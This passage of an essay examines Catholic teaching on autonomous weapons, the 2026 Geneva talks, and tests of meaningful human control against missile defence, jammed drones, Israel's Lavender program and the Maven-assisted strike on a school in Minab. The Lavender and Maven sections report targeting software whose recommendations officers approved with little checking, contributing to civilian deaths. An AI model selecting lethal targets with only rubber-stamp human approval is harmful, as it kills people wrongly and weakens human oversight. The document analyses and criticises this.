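Benanti discussed the encyclical in *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*, an interview with the Italian news site Decode39. The interviewer used the word "disarming" in the introduction, but Benanti did not, and he did not discuss war or weapons. He said the problem today "is not the algorithm itself" but the concentration of computing power in a few private, transnational hands without democratic accountability. He compared Leo XIV with Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* was, in Benanti's view, about who controlled workers' lives, not steam engines.

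He also said he had contributed to the long process behind the encyclical as scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, which Francis set up for this work. This does not mean he drafted the paragraphs on war.

His diagnosis of concentrated private power only partly fits weapons. Private companies build much of the software, but armies belong to states, and a democratic state can hold its generals accountable at home and still let machines choose targets abroad. Nationalising the arms companies would address much of the concern about private power, but the encyclical's rule against delegation would apply equally to a state-owned weapon.

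### A ban, a duty of control and a moral rule

Francis made three demands in a few lines: a ban on autonomous weapons, more human control, and a rule that no machine may choose to kill. These are easy to confuse, but an army could meet one and violate another.

A ban is a law between states that takes a kind of weapon out of use, however careful a particular officer would have been with it. It needs a definition precise enough for governments to apply. A duty of control lets states keep the weapon but regulates each attack. Control can increase by degrees, which is why Francis could ask for "ever greater" control. For example, a navy that gives a helicopter crew better sonar data before they drop a torpedo increases control while keeping the torpedo.

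The moral rule does not depend on governments. An engineer who accepts it has a reason to refuse to write targeting software today, even if her country's law allows it. Benanti told Decode39 that the encyclical challenges the conscience of each Catholic, and refusing such work would be one way to act on that challenge.

Owuamanam wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limits the rest. Depending on those limits, an army might still be able to send an autonomous munition after tanks with crews inside, which would obey the treaty but break Francis's rule. Francis's rule allows a gun that automatically shoots down incoming rockets, because the gun does not choose to kill anyone, but a ban on every autonomous weapon would prohibit it.

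Francis demanded more human control over autonomous weapons now and a ban later. States that dislike the ban can therefore increase control slightly and stop there.

### Geneva, November 2026

Leo returned to the subject on 30 October 2026, two weeks before the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were due to meet. Silverman reports that Leo encouraged them to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". Leo also said that decisions about life and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight".

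"Oversight" is a weaker word than Francis's, because someone can oversee a machine by letting it choose and stepping in only when it goes wrong. Leo's adjectives partly make up for this, since an officer who approves targets without knowing why the software picked them is not informed. Leo also rejected legal personhood for AI, saying it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity".

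Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the proposal failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The states left open whether it would be legally binding.

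About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The organisers had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia also objected to the rules of procedure. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

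ABC News attributes the Russian and American resistance to a wish for more freedom to develop such weapons. In *Non vietare le armi autonome è un fallimento per l'umanità*, the columnist Haski (2026) adds that all three opponents are fighting wars in which AI already plays a part. He thinks China is just as reluctant to accept limits but prefers to look like a leader of the global South, and could leave the veto to Moscow and Washington. These are outsiders' explanations, and governments may have reasons they would defend more openly, such as fear that a rival would cheat.

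Haski also writes that more than a hundred countries wanted to block these weapons and that three prevented a ban. That overstates it. The hundred countries supported binding rules, which could allow some autonomous weapons under human control. Even if the seven governments had got everything they proposed, the result could have been a duty to keep weapons under human control and a few prohibitions, less than the ban Francis and Leo asked for.

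Some observers now want states to negotiate elsewhere, without the need for consensus, as governments did for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the three that objected in Geneva would probably stay out. Benanti considers enforcement the real problem with a treaty on AI, but that would come later, because the countries that most need to accept a rule on autonomous weapons have not yet agreed to have one.

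## What counts as meaningful human control: three hard cases

Benanti and Maffettone left open what makes human control meaningful, but Amoroso and Tamburrini, whose work they drew on, have worked out a detailed answer. Applying that answer to missile defences, jammed drones and targeting software shows what Benanti's stated standard implies for them, though not what he thinks of them.

### Three roles and five levels of control

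Amoroso and Tamburrini consider control meaningful only if the human stops errors, answers for the attack and makes the moral decision about life and death.

A human safeguard is useful even if machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, because the machines' mistakes are different. Image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that anyone looking at the picture would notice.

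Responsibility depends on what a commander can foresee. Amoroso and Tamburrini use Johannes Himmelreich's test, under which a commander controls an outcome if he can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen without that order. The commander therefore has to know that the battlefield resembles the one he expects. In a crowded, fast-moving fight he often can't know this, and if the weapon hits the wrong target he can plead that he could not have predicted it.

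They then distinguish five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets by itself, following goals that people set beforehand.

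By default, a person must select the target, with or without a program's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons, depending on the mission, the surroundings and what the weapon can do. Human approval could be enough if people had already chosen the target while planning the operation, or if the attack took place somewhere without civilians, such as the high seas. Human supervision could be enough only for defensive weapons used against objects. A weapon could be fully autonomous only if its area and time of operation were so limited that each targeting decision could clearly be traced to a person.

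The Dutch government proposed a simpler rule, that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that nobody would then check on a munition such as the Harpy NG while it patrols. They also reject a ban on all autonomy, because it would outlaw missile defences whose legality nobody has disputed.

### Missile defence

Israel's Iron Dome, the American Phalanx and Germany's MANTIS shoot down incoming missiles and shells. An attack may leave only seconds to respond, so software chooses what to fire at. People made their decisions earlier, when they installed the system, set what counts as a threat and switched it on.

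Amoroso and Tamburrini think supervision may be enough here. They say the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons similarly permits supervised systems to defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the systems do not select humans as targets.

But a supervisor who cannot react in time cannot effectively veto an individual shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves say that supervising fast offensive weapons would leave "only the illusion of meaningful human control". They add that people trust a machine too much when their only job is to override it. A sailor beside a Phalanx gun has the same problem. He can switch it off before a friendly aircraft arrives, or after it has fired at the wrong target, but he probably can't stop the first mistake.

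The better argument for these systems is that their targets are objects. Nobody's dignity is at stake when a rocket explodes in the air, and waiting for a human decision could kill the people underneath. This argument fails if the software mistakes an airliner for a missile. So missile defence meets the standard where operators know the airspace is clear, but may not meet it beside a busy airport. The model also allows exceptions only by international agreement, and states have not concluded one, so on a strict reading even Iron Dome has no exception for now.

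Leo writes in his encyclical that people may not entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. Read literally, this could forbid automatic missile defence, because destroying a missile is irreversible. But Leo also upholds the right to self-defence, and he was probably thinking of irreversible harm to people.

### A drone that loses its radio link

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so developers have written software that lets a drone finish an attack alone. Whether a human controls that attack depends mostly on who picked the target before the link failed.

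Suppose the pilot marks a tank on his screen and then loses the link, and the drone follows the tank on its own for the last ten seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini assign the highest level of human control to munitions that lock on to a target a person has already selected, and to a salvo of missiles that divides a particular line of tanks among its missiles. The pilot chose the tank and decided to attack it, so this case meets the standard. He can't call off the drone if the crew climbs out to surrender, but the same is true of a gunner who has fired a shell.

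Unlike a shell, which flies to a place, the drone follows whatever its software identifies as the same tank. If the tank drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out, the drone may hit the tractor. Under Himmelreich's test, the pilot would then have controlled the launch but not the outcome. Engineers could reduce this danger by making the drone crash harmlessly whenever it loses sight of its target.

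If the link fails before the pilot has found a target and the drone starts searching for one, he has much less control. The British Brimstone missile has a similar mode, in which it looks for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but would not make an exception for it, because the missile rather than the operator seems to pick the target. An earlier version worked only this way, which conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missiles modified to let people select targets with a laser. With the searching drone, too, a person decides that something in the area should be destroyed and software chooses what, so the pilot's control does not meet the standard.

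This verdict puts an army defending its country at a disadvantage, because the enemy can take away its permission to attack by jamming the link. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human to approve an attack on people even where there are no civilians, and jamming prevents that approval. Benanti and Maffettone could reply that a just cause does not license every means. That reply is consistent, but some of the defender's soldiers may die because of it.

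### Lavender

An army can also lack meaningful control over decision-support software, which only proposes targets. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used a program of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war told him that the army treated the program's output "as if it were a human decision". One officer said that approving a target took about twenty seconds, mostly to check that the target was a man. The program was reportedly about 90% accurate.

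The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts examined each target independently.

If the officers are right, someone who approved targets without a break would get through 180 in an hour. The program would have marked about 18 of them wrongly, and checking that the targets were men would catch few of these errors. Lavender selected the targets, and the officers' decisions were only a formality. A court could find out who had approved a strike, but the approval would reflect very little judgement.

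Amoroso and Tamburrini would require more than extra time spent on each name. Under their model, just approving a program's selection is too little control in a crowded city unless people have already chosen the target themselves. They also want the software to explain its suggestions in terms that officers can understand. If, as the army says, its analysts independently built the case against each person, then people both chose the targets and approved the attacks, and the standard could be met. Whether it was met depends on how much checking people did between the program's listing someone and the bombing, and the army holds the records that could show this.

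A week after Francis spoke to the G7, the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano published *AI that kills* (2024), which referred to reporting on Gaza by the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call and called what was happening there "a dramatic warning".

### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported that it killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) recounts that the mission rejected the possibility that the missiles were meant for the military site next door.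 The Americans hit the building they had aimed at, so the error was in choosing it as a target.

The building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. The school had its own website, but American military records still listed the location as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Sgourdou (2026), relaying a CNN report for HuffPost Greece, writes that military staff ignored warnings about old entries in the database.

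Sources disagree more about the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software for the Pentagon. Maven combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence, and can suggest targets and rank ways of attacking them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They blamed the strike on the analysts who had compiled the target list and overlooked changes in satellite images.

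Bloomberg later reported that Maven had played a larger part, citing people involved in the military's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, Maven recommended the mislabelled site for attack on the first day, and some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. The software had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike.

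Both accounts could be true. Analysts may have left an error in the records, which Maven then turned into a recommendation that other people failed to check. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Members of Congress were already asking for the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by late October, so how much Maven contributed to the strike remains uncertain.

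On this evidence, people put the site in the records, Maven helped choose it for the first day, and a human probably decided to strike. The strike still did not meet the standard. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let an officer simply approve a target that people had chosen in advance, but only after confirming that nothing had changed that could make the attack unlawful. A new wall and a school are changes that could make it unlawful.

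Albergotti's sources also give a reason to use more AI. Albergotti argues that software would probably not have made this error, because an internet search could have revealed the school. People cannot examine everything without help. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a estimate by an executive of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

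Benanti's standard allows software that warns an officer about a possible school. The warning makes the officer a better safeguard, and such software comes close to the self-doubting AI that Benanti has wished for. But officers may take the absence of a warning as proof that a target is lawful.

### Albert's case for responsible military AI

Six weeks after Leo published his encyclical, the political scientist Craig Douglas Albert defended limited military use of AI in *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (2026). He agrees with the pope that no army should use fully autonomous weapons, but he wants democracies to keep developing other military AI, including software that helps people select targets.

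His first premise is that war persists and that fighting can sometimes prevent more harm than pacifism. He presents this as a disagreement with Leo, whose encyclical calls just war theory "outdated". *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* (Winright, 2026) examines the question in its title. The sentence that calls the theory outdated also preserves the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense", which leaves room for some wars. Benanti has even less reason to object to this premise, since he and Maffettone argued from just war theory.

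Albert argues that AI could spare civilians by identifying targets better, noticing when civilians approach and estimating the likely damage of a strike more accurately. He admits that there is too little evidence that it does so in practice, and that Iran and Gaza support Pope Leo's fears. Leo replies that AI makes conflict faster and more impersonal, "reducing victims to data", and makes it easier to resort to violence. Both men could be right, because software might make each strike more accurate while commanders order many more strikes.

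Albert's third premise is that if democracies give up military AI while authoritarian states and armed groups adopt it, the vulnerable people Leo wants to protect will be in more danger. This is a good argument against giving up all military AI, but Benanti asks for human control, and Leo says that the use of AI in war must face "the most rigorous ethical constraints", which implies that some uses may be permissible. The argument is also a problem for Albert's own position, because if an enemy gained an advantage from fully autonomous weapons, the fear of falling behind would be a reason to build those too. He needs a moral limit that holds even when keeping it puts a country at a disadvantage, such as one based on the dignity that he and Leo both invoke.

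Finally, Albert believes that governments can make the necessary limits enforceable, including meaningful human control, auditing and accountability, testing, legal review and democratic oversight. He wants Congress to withhold money from programs that fail to comply, and the United States to make similar standards a condition of military cooperation with its allies. This partly answers Benanti's worry that there is no global police, because a legislature can stop paying for a weapon without anyone else's permission, but it would not restrain countries outside the arrangement.

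Albert concedes that present rules are inadequate. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, and officers under time pressure may approve targets mechanically. Albert also criticises a revised American targeting doctrine in which AI would start actions and humans would monitor them. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow that much autonomy only for defences against objects. Leo's rule against delegating lethal force is another objection to the doctrine.

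The remaining dispute is over what armies should do before such limits exist. Albert thinks pausing development would be more dangerous than continuing, and suspects that Leo would prefer a pause. But Albert's argument depends on safeguards that he says are not yet in place, so it supports building and testing better software now much more clearly than it supports using today's software to select people for attack.
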